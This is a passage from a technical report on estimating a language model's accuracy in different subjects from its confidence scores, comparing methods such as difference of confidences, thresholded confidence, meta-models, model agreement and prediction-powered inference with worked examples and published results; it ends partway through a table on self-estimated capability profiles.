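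A model can have a large shape error and still rank subjects in the right order. Suppose its average confidences are 75%, 70% and 65% in three subjects where its accuracy is 95%, 75% and 55%. The shape error is 10 points, but the order is right. The error comes only from the confidences being too close together, as happens when $b$ is 0.25.

### The chance of ordering two regions correctly

Let $t$ be the standard deviation of $d(r)$ across regions and $s$ the standard deviation of single confidences within a region. The average of $n$ confidences then has an error variance of $t^2 + s^2/n$. Subtracting one region from another doubles that variance, while the true difference contributes $b$ times the gap in accuracy. The order is right when the result has the right sign, which happens with probability

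$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{b \cdot \text{gap}}{\sqrt{2t^2 + 2s^2/n}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above the mean. $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is 84% and $\Phi(2)$ is 98%. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used similar reasoning in 1927 to analyse how people compare pairs of things, such as weights or handwriting samples.

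Take $s = 0.25$, $n = 200$, $t = 0.05$ and $b = 1$. The expression under the square root is 0.005 + 0.000625, and its root is 0.075, so a gap of 15 points is two standard deviations. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Gap in true accuracy | Chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 97.7% |
| Smaller gap | 3 points | 66% |
| 25 cases per region | 15 points | 93% |
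| Unlimited cases | 15 points | 98.3% |
| $t$ = 0.15 | 15 points | 76% |
| $b$ = 0.3 | 15 points | 73% |

With 200 cases per region, noise accounts for only a ninth of the variance, so collecting more cases hardly helps. Even 25 cases give a fairly good estimate. The estimate's quality depends most on whether the system's overconfidence varies from region to region, and whether its confidence falls far enough when its accuracy does.

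The formula assumes that $d(r)$ is normally distributed, that the two regions' errors are independent, and that all regions share the same $b$, $s$ and $t$. It also assumes that the confidences within a region are independent, which they often aren't, for example when ten questions refer to one passage. If the confidences within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3, 200 questions give only about as much information as 54 independent ones. In the example, this lowers the chance of ordering the two regions correctly from 98% to 96%.

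Related regions may well share part of their error. A model that is overconfident in chemistry might also be overconfident in biology, in which case some of $d(r)$ cancels along with $a$. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) show the same effect for two models' benchmark scores in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is about 70% of what it would be if the scores were independent. Applying that correlation to the regional errors in the row with $t = 0.15$ raises the chance from 76% to 84%.

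The assumption that $d(r)$ is normally distributed is the hardest to defend. The average of 200 confidences will be close to normal whatever the individual values look like, but no similar rule applies to the region-specific errors of a few regions. A system could have tiny errors in nineteen subjects and an enormous one in the twentieth. The formula would then understate how reliable the comparison is for most pairs and greatly overstate it for any pair that includes the twentieth subject.

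### How closely confidence follows accuracy

There is good evidence that $b$ is usually above zero but often well below 1. In the study of questions with multiple correct answers, Wang and colleagues compared six domains, such as rivers and awards, and found that confidence was higher in the domains where accuracy was higher. Every question used the template "Name one X that satisfies Y", so differences in phrasing don't explain the result.

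*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating $b$. The researchers gave 11 models a person's sex and current age. Each model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year window, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year window, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. From the one-year window to the 20-year window, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and average confidence rose by 46, so $b$ was about 0.56.

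$b$ varied widely between models. The researchers calculated how fast each model's overconfidence grew as the best achievable success rate fell. That growth is approximately $1 - b$ when a model performs close to the best rate, so $b$ is about 0.83 for the five reasoning models and 0.27 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a $b$ of almost zero, with confidence that averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. With the other values from the worked example, confidence orders a 15-point gap correctly 95% of the time when $b$ is 0.83 and 71% of the time when it is 0.27.

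These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test was also unusually easy in one respect, because the question states the size of the window. A one-year window indicates that guessing correctly is hard, but nothing in an ordinary law question indicates that the model is weak in law.

A $b$ below 1 isn't necessarily a flaw in the system. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), which is about people, models confidence as a mixture of a noisy signal about performance and a prior expectation. The prior pulls confidence down when the signal is high and up when it is low. Suppose a system expects to get 75% right in a typical subject and gives its subject-specific signal a weight of 0.6. In a subject where the signal is 95%, its confidence will be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 75 = 87%. Where the signal is 55%, its confidence will be 63%, so a 40-point difference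 in signal becomes a 24-point difference in confidence.

This kind of compression doesn't change the order of the regions. The weight of 0.6 shrinks errors in the signal as much as it shrinks real differences, so the ratio between them stays the same. A small $b$ hurts the estimate when the errors don't shrink with it. In the worked example with $b = 0.3$, $t$ stayed at 5 points of confidence, which is equivalent to 17 points of accuracy, so the result was slightly worse than with $t = 0.15$ and $b = 1$.

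For the same reason, steady confidence isn't a good sign in itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six language models on guessing an author's age and found that DeepSeek V4's confidence had a mean of 88.0 and a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Its $s$ was low because its confidence was nearly constant, and that confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right. Three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more confident when they were wrong. If $b$ were negative between regions too, the formula would give a chance below 50% of ordering them correctly, and more data would make the wrong order more likely.

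*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had language models take a graduate economics exam and rate the difficulty of each task. On the standard versions, accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters the models rated easiest, 59% in the next quarter and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest. The ratings were a coarse signal that identified the hardest tasks but didn't distinguish between the easier ones.

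### Errors that more readings don't remove

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) directly tests how well averaged confidences can estimate accuracy. The experiment sampled 20 answers to each question and used a probe on the model's hidden state to get a confidence for each answer. It then estimated the model's true accuracy on each question in two ways, by averaging the confidences and by checking the same number of answers. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error for a Qwen model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

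| Evidence used | Average confidence | Share of checked answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| 10 answers | 0.187 | 0.077 |

One confidence was slightly more informative than one checked answer, since a checked answer can only be right or wrong. With ten answers, the error in the share of checked answers that were correct fell to about a third of its single-answer level, as expected from averaging independent results. The error of the averaged confidences barely fell. Splitting that error into a part that averages out and a part that doesn't suggests that about 0.18 would remain no matter how many confidences were averaged.

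That floor applies to single questions. Over a region of 200 questions, much of the error will cancel, because the model is too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others. Only the error that a region's questions share remains in $d(r)$. The size of this shared error is the main unknown in the method, and it surely varies between systems, confidence signals and sets of regions.

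### Good discrimination and the wrong order

A high AUROC within each region doesn't rule out a large $d(r)$. Suppose a model answers ten questions in history and ten in law.

| | History | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8, each at 80% | 5, each at 99% |
| Wrong answers | 2, each at 60% | 5, each at 90% |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 76% | 94.5% |

Within each subject, the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet they make law look far stronger than history. The problem appears only in comparisons across subjects. Every wrong law answer has a higher confidence than every right history answer, so those 40 pairs are all in the wrong order. The AUROC for all 20 answers is 0.56, hardly better than chance.

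Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found a similar difference in a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, which suggests that the score worked about equally well for both groups. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the score ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the groups reversed, the figure was 81%. The score was also calibrated within each group, so the group averages weren't in the wrong order, as they were in the history and law example. The result shows that measurements within groups can't establish how scores compare between them.

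In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested whether a model's average confidence ranks tasks in the same order as its accuracy. They used seven multiple-choice tasks and measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.68. But it ordered the seven tasks slightly worse, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.68. The newer Qwen3.5-4B was best on all counts, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and an AUROC of 0.79.

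With seven tasks, swapping a single pair in the ranking can produce the difference between 0.61 and 0.68, so it is not strong evidence that the larger model was worse at ordering the tasks. The more useful finding is that Qwen3-1.7B's mean confidence still ordered the tasks fairly well despite being off by 33 points on a typical task. Its rank correlation of 0.68 corresponds to roughly three out of four pairs in the right order. The tasks also had different numbers of options, which affects the top probability and so probably added to $d(r)$.

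AUROC is a poor stand-in for capability. Across the six subject groups in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, Cacioli found a correlation of just 0.01 within models between a subject's accuracy and its AUROC. The AUROC profiles were also unstable. When he split each model's questions at random into two halves, the typical correlation between the two profiles was only 0.08.

### Comparison with a small labelled sample

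An alternative to collecting 200 confidences is to mark 25 answers per region. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of each region's score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 25}$, or about 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 13 points, so marking ranks two regions 15 points apart correctly about 88% of the time. Confidence does better when $t$ is 0.05 (98%) and worse when $t$ is 0.15 (76%).

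Setting the two error variances equal gives the number of marked answers needed to match the estimate from $n$ confidences, $m = b^2 \times 0.21 / (t^2 + s^2/n)$, again at 70% accuracy. In the worked example, 200 confidences match about 75 marked answers. That falls to 9 if $t$ is 0.15 instead, or to 7 if $b$ is 0.3 instead. An evaluator can't know which of these figures applies without measuring $t$ and $b$.

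The table compares two ways of estimating accuracy on each real task in Cho and colleagues' data, using either mean confidence or a random set of marked answers. It shows the average error of each method in percentage points.

| Model | Mean confidence | 4 marked answers | 16 marked answers | 64 marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
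| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

Four marked answers gave a better estimate than mean confidence for both Qwen3 models, but for Qwen3.5-4B, mean confidence was better than 16 marked answers. This comparison penalizes confidence for being too high or too low overall, which wouldn't affect the order of the tasks.

Unlike estimates based on confidence, estimates based on marked answers have an error that keeps shrinking towards zero as the sample grows, but it shrinks slowly. If two regions differ in accuracy by 3 points, ranking them correctly 98% of the time would take about 1,900 marked answers in each. Longjohn and colleagues give an example of two models whose true accuracies on a task are 50% and 52.5%. Over 200 questions they score 50% and 57.5%. That gap is three times the true one, which is quite ordinary for a sample of that size.

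An evaluator can also combine confidence with labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses a few labels to measure the bias in the average confidence.

### Decisions that a coarse estimate can support

A coarse estimate is most useful for deciding where to look first. Suppose an evaluator has average confidences for ten subjects but can mark answers in only three. One subject is 15 points weaker than the other nine, which are equally strong. With the values from the worked example, the weak subject has the lowest average 88% of the time. This is less than the 98% for a single pair because any of the nine other subjects could have the lowest average by chance. But the weak subject is among the lowest three about 98% of the time, so marking answers in all three is much safer than relying on the lowest average alone.

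The marking matters because some subject will always come last. If all ten subjects were equally strong, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages would still be about 16 points. A 15-point difference is decent evidence of a real gap if the two subjects were picked in advance, but it could easily come from the errors alone if they are the best and worst of ten.

A coarse estimate is also good enough for decisions that are easy to reverse. A company could send its chatbot's answers in the two least confident subjects to a human reviewer, and if the chatbot turns out to do well in one of them, the company has only wasted some of the reviewer's time. Removing human review from the most confident subjects is riskier, because a subject with a large positive $d(r)$ will tend to be among them.

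A decision with a fixed pass mark requires knowing how accurate the system is in each subject, as well as how the subjects rank. If a tutoring service requires 90% accuracy, an average confidence of 93% doesn't show that a subject passes, even if it is the highest of all the subjects. The service first has to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, which requires marked answers.

These averages are a poor way to choose between two models, because each model has its own baseline level of confidence. In the test on guessing an author's age, mean confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across the six models, and confidence predicted which model had produced an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference between two models' averages therefore mostly reflects each model's tendency to give high numbers.

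## Predicting accuracy on new tasks from confidence

To apply a pass mark, an evaluator needs an accuracy figure for each subject, but marking every answer takes a lot of work. Several algorithms predict accuracy on unmarked answers from the system's confidence. Most of them also use a labelled sample from a familiar task, which shows how confidence relates to accuracy there. The algorithms make different assumptions about what stays the same on the new task.

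### Average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC

The simplest prediction is the *average confidence* on the new cases:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = \bar{c}_{\text{new}}$$

It requires no marked answers, but it is right only if the system is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average.

*Difference of confidences* (DOC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the accuracy on the familiar task and adds the change in mean confidence:

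$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{fam}} + (\bar{c}_{\text{new}} - \bar{c}_{\text{fam}})$$

DOC assumes that the system is overconfident by the same amount on both tasks. If confidence falls only half as much as accuracy, DOC predicts a drop of 10 points when accuracy actually drops by 20.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts cases instead of averaging percentages. It finds the threshold $\tau$ for which the share of familiar cases below it equals the familiar error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate:

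$$\text{share}_{\text{fam}}(c < \tau) = 1 - A_{\text{fam}} \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = 1 - \text{share}_{\text{new}}(c < \tau)$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of familiar cases right with a mean confidence of 88%, and its mean confidence on new cases is 79%. ATC sets its threshold so that 20% of the familiar cases fall below it, because the model got 20% wrong. Suppose 31% of the new cases fall below the same threshold.

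| Method | Marked answers needed | Assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | None | Mean confidence equals accuracy on the new task | 79% |
| DOC | Familiar task | Overconfidence is the same on both tasks | 80 + (79 − 88) = 71% |
| ATC | Familiar task | The share below the threshold still equals the error rate | 100 − 31 = 69% |

The average-confidence estimate of 79% is probably too high because it doesn't correct for the eight points of overconfidence on the familiar task. We can't tell from the confidences alone whether DOC or ATC is closer to the true accuracy.

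ATC can predict accuracy well even when its threshold separates right answers from wrong ones badly. The number of wrong answers above the threshold only has to equal the number of right answers below it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives figures that illustrate this, although it used a fixed threshold of 0.5. On a set where about 80% of the answers were right, the token probability was above the threshold for 87.1% of the right answers and 44.4% of the wrong ones. The threshold filtered out wrong answers poorly, but about 79% of all answers were above it, which is close to the true accuracy. A prediction for a new task is right only if the two numbers are equal there too.

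Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC depends only on the order of the confidences, because it only counts cases. If a system compresses all its percentages into a narrow range, the ATC estimate therefore stays the same, as AUROC does, while average confidence becomes useless. With two labels, the top probability and entropy put cases in the same order and so give the same estimate, but with three or more labels they can differ. After tests on three text datasets, Maaz and colleagues recommend the top probability.

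ATC also needs a signal that takes many different values, but stated confidence often takes only a few. Suppose a model states 95% on 30% of its answers, 90% on half of them and 80% on the rest. Any threshold then puts 0%, 20%, 70% or 100% of the answers below it. If the familiar error rate is 40%, the closest available share is 20%, so ATC is off by 20 points even on the familiar task. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) argues that researchers have largely overlooked this problem because they concentrate on calibration and ranking.

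### Grouping cases by confidence

Another approach measures accuracy separately at each level of confidence. Suppose the model in the example is right on 92% of familiar cases when its confidence is above 90%, 74% when it is between 80% and 90%, and 59% when it is below 80%. If the new cases split 35%, 34% and 31% among these groups, the predicted accuracy is 0.35 × 92 + 0.34 × 74 + 0.31 × 59, or about 76%. This assumes that an answer with a given confidence is as likely to be right on the new task as on the old one.

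In *Aries*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a version of this for image classifiers. They ran each image through the network 50 times, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and used the share of runs that gave the most common label as the confidence. They averaged the resulting accuracy estimate with a second one based on the share of images on which all the runs agreed. The predictions were off by 0.03 to 2.6 points on two image collections and 13 kinds of altered images, such as brightened ones. Garg and colleagues tested a similar method that used ordinary confidence, and it was off by about 10 points on damaged versions of images from CIFAR-10, one of the same two collections.

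### Tests on images and reviews

Garg and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on one set of data and predicted their accuracy on changed versions of it. The table gives the average error of these predictions in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the familiar data. The ATC column uses the top probability, and the disagreement column uses the share of cases on which two separately trained copies of a model give different answers.

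| New data | Average confidence | DOC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photos | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet photos with blur, noise etc. | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
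| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

ATC was the best of these methods in every row. Temperature scaling also mattered a lot. Without it, average confidence was off by 24.6 points on the blurred and noisy photos.

The last two rows are the most relevant to a capability profile. In those tests, the classifier had to recognise a category from subtypes it had never seen in training, as if it had learned "dog" from some breeds and was tested only on others. Testing an AI system on a new school subject is more like this than like testing it on blurred photos. Even ATC's accuracy predictions were off by 14 to 20 points, an error that could hide a serious weakness.

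A line fitted to DOC's predictions and true accuracy on several labeled datasets can be used to adjust its predictions on new ones. On the living things with new subtypes, a line fitted to familiar subtypes cut DOC's error from 24 points to 13. The line still didn't fit well because confidence and accuracy were related differently for the new subtypes.

### A second model trained on confidence distributions

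The mean doesn't show how confidence varies between answers. Two tasks can both have a mean confidence of 75%, even if every answer in one gets about 75%, while in the other half the answers get 100% and half get 50%. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a second model, called a *meta-model*, to predict accuracy from the whole distribution of confidences.

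The confidences for a task go in order from lowest to highest, and the meta-model receives evenly spaced points from that list, such as every fifth percentile. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are these points and $g$ is the trained meta-model, the prediction is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = g(q_1, \dots, q_d)$$

Training $g$ requires many past tasks with marked answers. One version of $g$ finds the three past tasks whose confidence distributions are most similar to the new task's and uses their accuracies. Another, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. The two performed about equally well on average. Both assume that the distribution of confidences relates to accuracy in the new task much as it did in past tasks.

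Fu and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 91 datasets, some multiple-choice and some with free-form answers. Each prompt included three to five solved examples. The researchers trained the meta-model on four-fifths of the datasets in a collection and used it to predict accuracy on the rest. The next table shows the average prediction errors, in percentage points, on MMLU subjects. The first method doesn't use confidence and always predicts the average accuracy on the training subjects.

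| Model | Average accuracy | Same guess for every subject | Average confidence | ATC | Meta-model (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 26.7% | 3.5 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| OPT-13B | 26.8% | 4.3 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 31.1% | 5.3 | 5.5 | 20.3 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 45.5% | 9.9 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 |

For the first three models, confidence predicted accuracy no better than the constant guess. These models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so they had few real strengths to detect. LLaMA-13B's accuracy varied much more between subjects, and both average confidence and the meta-model halved the error of the constant guess. The meta-model hardly improved on average confidence, even though it used the distribution of confidence scores.

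The meta-model was more useful on a second collection of multiple-choice datasets. For OPT-13B, its error was 2.5 points, compared with 11.5 for the constant guess, but average confidence after temperature scaling was almost as good, at 2.7. On the free-answer datasets, the best meta-model beat the constant guess and ATC for all four language models.

ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points across all these experiments, though it had done so well on images. This is probably because Garg and colleagues usually kept the labels and changed the pictures, while Fu and colleagues applied thresholds from one task to an entirely different one. A threshold that suits four-option history questions won't necessarily suit yes-or-no questions about a passage.

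More unmarked questions improved the estimates. For OPT-13B on the second multiple-choice collection, the meta-model's best case, the mean error fell from 3.92 points with 200 unmarked questions per dataset to 2.56 with 1,000. If all the error came from noise, five times as many questions would have reduced it to about 1.75. By a rough calculation, around two points of error would remain with unlimited questions.

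Fu and colleagues also compared the meta-model with marking a small sample from the new task. The meta-model was at least as accurate as marking 16 examples in 10 of 12 combinations of language model and dataset collection, and matched marking 128 in two of them. On average, it saved marking about 40 examples per task. This makes it useful to someone who already has dozens of marked tasks, but not worthwhile for someone who would have to mark them first.

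The meta-model was weak at finer distinctions. When the researchers used it to choose the best prompt for a task, they got only 15.6% of the accuracy gain that the best prompt would have given over an average one. Its predictions were off by several points, which was probably too much to distinguish between prompts with similar accuracy.

### Evidence from newer models

Fu and colleagues left out models trained to follow instructions, partly because that training may hurt calibration. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that calibration error on MMLU rose after instruction training from 0.03 to 0.18 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.01 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Raw average confidence is therefore a risky estimate of accuracy for the kind of model used as a chatbot. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with seven tasks, it differed from actual accuracy by 6 to 33 points.

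Corrections that use no marked answers work better for some models than for others. The one in *Calibration without Ground Truth* reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error to 0.05, as good as temperature scaling with marked answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it left an error of 0.14, compared with 0.04 for temperature scaling.

Average confidence is better at showing which tasks a model will do well on. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models predict outcomes from table rows. GPT-4o's mean confidence on a task's unlabeled rows correlated strongly with its performance on that task. Its predictions of its own performance from only a task description correlated less strongly. This supports trusting a profile built from a model's confidence on individual examples over one the model states about itself. The paper measured performance by AUROC,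 so the result is about ranking tasks and doesn't show that mean confidence predicts the accuracy itself.

In the same experiment, the researchers tried a substitute for marked answers. They hid a known column of the table, such as a person's age, and measured how well each model could fill it in. For every model tested, these scores were poor predictors of performance on the real question. Good performance on a task that is easy to check may therefore be a bad guide to performance on the task that matters.

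*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) replaces ATC's threshold with a classifier that predicts whether each answer is wrong. The estimated accuracy is one minus the share of answers predicted to be wrong. The paper evaluates these estimates by rank correlation, which is a sensible test if the main goal is to find the weakest areas.

A model can forecast accuracy on a test even before the questions exist. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests and gave their confidence in each prediction. Their predictions tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. This link was stronger for tests from 2023 and 2024 than for those from 2025, possibly because the models had seen material similar to the older tests in training.

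### Why no method works for every change

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about who holds which public office, and an election then changes half of the correct answers. The questions and the model's confidences stay the same, but its accuracy roughly halves. No formula that uses only the questions and the confidences can detect the drop.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that even someone who knows everything about the familiar data, and exactly which new cases will come up, can't determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without assumptions strong enough to determine the correct answers too. Suppose two classifiers give different answers to one kind of question and the same answers to everything else. If a method could calculate both accuracies, comparing them would show which answer is right. Calculating every classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as solving the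 task itself.

The same new cases can also fit two ordinary explanations that imply different accuracies. Garg and colleagues show this with overlapping bell curves, but a medical example is simpler. A classifier calls a patient ill if a scan shows a spot. In the familiar clinic, half the patients are ill, and spots appear in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In a new clinic, 78% of scans show a spot, compared with 60% in the familiar one.

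| Explanation | What stays the same | Accuracy in the new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| More patients are ill (*label shift*) | How often ill and healthy patients have spots | 86% |
| Spots are more common (*covariate shift*) | How often a patient with or without a spot is ill | 78% |

If the classifier was perfectly calibrated in the familiar clinic, its confidence is 75% for scans with a spot and 87.5% for scans without one. Average confidence and DOC then both predict 78% accuracy in the new clinic, whichever explanation is true. This prediction is correct if spots have become more common, but 8 points too low if illness has become more common.

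The proof rules out a method that works for every change, but a method can still work for the changes that usually occur. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that relies partly on a misleading clue, much as an image classifier might use the background to recognise an animal. ATC predicts this classifier's accuracy exactly, however unreliable the clue becomes. If the range of the genuinely informative feature shrinks instead, ATC overestimates accuracy. It therefore helps to consider how the new task differs before choosing a method.

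### Agreement between models

Agreement between models is another source of accuracy estimates. The disagreement method in the image tests trains the same kind of model twice on the same data, with different random settings. It then treats the share of new cases on which the two differ as the error rate:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = 1 - \text{share}_{\text{new}}(\text{model 1} \neq \text{model 2})$$

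This works only if the models' errors overlap by the right amount. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has many possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree on 64% of the questions, so the estimate is too low. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, so the estimate is 100%, which is too high. The estimate is correct only if they agree on 80% of the questions.

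With yes-or-no questions, the rate at which classifiers agree is also not enough to tell whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and so do two that are each right 10% of the time. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) resolves this by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance.

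The method also uses logic to find errors. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Across many phrases, contradictions like this help to estimate each classifier's error rate. On four datasets, the estimated accuracies were within a few percent of the true ones. Many subjects have no known rules about which answers contradict each other. The method still works without such rules, but it then relies only on agreement between classifiers.

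Shared mistakes are a practical problem for current language models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of leading models on four sets of financial questions and measured how consistent their answers were under ten kinds of variation. Both families gave some consistent but wrong answers, even when the researchers counted only perfectly consistent ones. An accuracy estimate based on agreement counts all of these errors as correct answers.

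### Correcting the estimate with a few marked answers

A random sample of marked answers from the new task removes the need to guess how overconfident the system is there. The estimator that Boyeau and colleagues use combines the sample with the confidences on unmarked cases:

$$\hat{A} = \underbrace{\lambda\,\bar{c}_{\text{unmarked}}}_{\text{confidence}} + \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{marked}} - \lambda\,\bar{c}_{\text{marked}}\right)}_{\text{correction}}$$

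The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate is just the score on the marked answers. This approach is called *prediction-powered inference*.

The model's mean confidence on the new task was 79%. If someone marks 50 more answers chosen at random and 35 are right, the model's score on them is 70%. Suppose its mean confidence on those 50 is 81%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 79 + (70 − 81) = 68%. The model is slightly more confident on the marked answers than on the rest, which suggests that they are slightly easier, so the formula lowers the 70% score by two points. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it lowers the score by one point.

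With $\lambda = 1$, this is the same calculation as DOC, except that DOC takes its correction from the familiar task. DOC therefore needs no marked answers from the new task, but it has to assume that overconfidence is the same on both tasks. When the correction comes from marked answers on the new task, the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, however badly calibrated the system is.

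The best $\lambda$ is the one that makes the estimate least noisy. With a very large number of unmarked cases, $n$ marked answers are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

ordinary ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between confidence and correctness on single answers. A system that reports 70% every time gives no benefit, while the imaginary System C from the opening comparison would make 50 marked answers worth about 88. Here, unlike with plain averages, the whole gain depends on discrimination within the subject.

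Boyeau and colleagues measured the gain for five image classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's own confidence and averaging over 250 random choices of marked images. Using confidence improved precision as much as having about 50% more marked images would have. In a second experiment, they estimated the relative strength of 20 language models by combining people's preferences between pairs of answers with GPT-4o-mini's judgements of the same answers. The gain was 20% to 25%.

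In a third experiment, on models that predict the effects of protein mutations, fixing $\lambda$ at 1 gave worse estimates than using the marked data alone. Choosing $\lambda$ from the data instead gave a gain of about 50%.

These gains are helpful but modest. At 70% accuracy, 50 marked answers give a standard error of 6.5 points, and a 50% gain reduces it to 5.3. Confidence looked much more valuable in the earlier worked example, where 200 confidences matched about 75 marked answers, because that example assumed the system was similarly overconfident in every subject. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption, but it gives up some of the potential benefit.

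The marked cases have to be a random sample of the cases the estimate is about. If a teacher marks only the answers with the lowest confidence, the correction fits those answers and may be wrong for the others. For the same reason, a capability profile requires marked answers from each subject. A single correction pooled over all subjects removes the error in the profile's overall level but not the error in its shape, meaning the differences between subjects.

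Unmarked cases can also help compare two models. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses them to test whether a new model is more accurate at maths than one with a long record of marked answers. Its experiments use pairs of models with similar accuracy, because ordinary tests quickly detect large differences.

When several classifiers do the same task, their combined scores contain more information than one classifier's confidence. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, look for clusters in these scores, such as one where most classifiers lean towards "toxic comment", and use a few marked cases to work out which label each cluster has. With 20 marked and 1,000 unmarked cases, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points across five yes-or-no tasks, compared with 3.4 points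 for the next best method. Compared with using only the marked cases, their error was 5.6 times smaller with 20 marked cases and 1.6 times smaller with 100.

Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance separately by age, sex and race for classifiers that predict serious outcomes in hospital patients. With 20 marked patients in total, the errors in their estimates were 2.4 to 5.3 times smaller than those from marking alone. This is close to what a capability profile needs, which is estimates for several regions from very few marks. But the method treats a given set of scores the same way in every group, so if all the classifiers were overconfident on one group, their estimated performance there would still be too high.

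## Comparing subjects to find strengths and weaknesses

A capability profile should put a system's subjects in roughly the right order, with the weakest near the bottom. In a stated profile, a model rates itself in each subject. Comparing these ratings with its marked answers shows how much the model can report about its own strengths.

### Self-estimates in 20 exam subjects

Yin and colleagues compared the stated profiles of their 18 models with the models' results in 50 sessions of 50 questions. Their profile score is one minus the average gap between the estimated accuracy $\hat{A}(r)$ and the measured accuracy $A(r)$:

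$$\text{profile score} = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \left|\hat{A}(r) - A(r)\right|$$

A perfect profile scores 1. GLM-5 had the highest score, 0.904, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest, 0.316.

Guessing 50% for every subject is an easy standard, and 14 of the 18 models beat it. A tougher standard uses the model's overall score in a session as the estimate for every subject. This *flat profile* contains no information about strengths or weaknesses. The table shows the profile scores for five models.

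| Model | 50% for every subject | Model's own estimates | Overall score for every subject |
|---|---|---|---|
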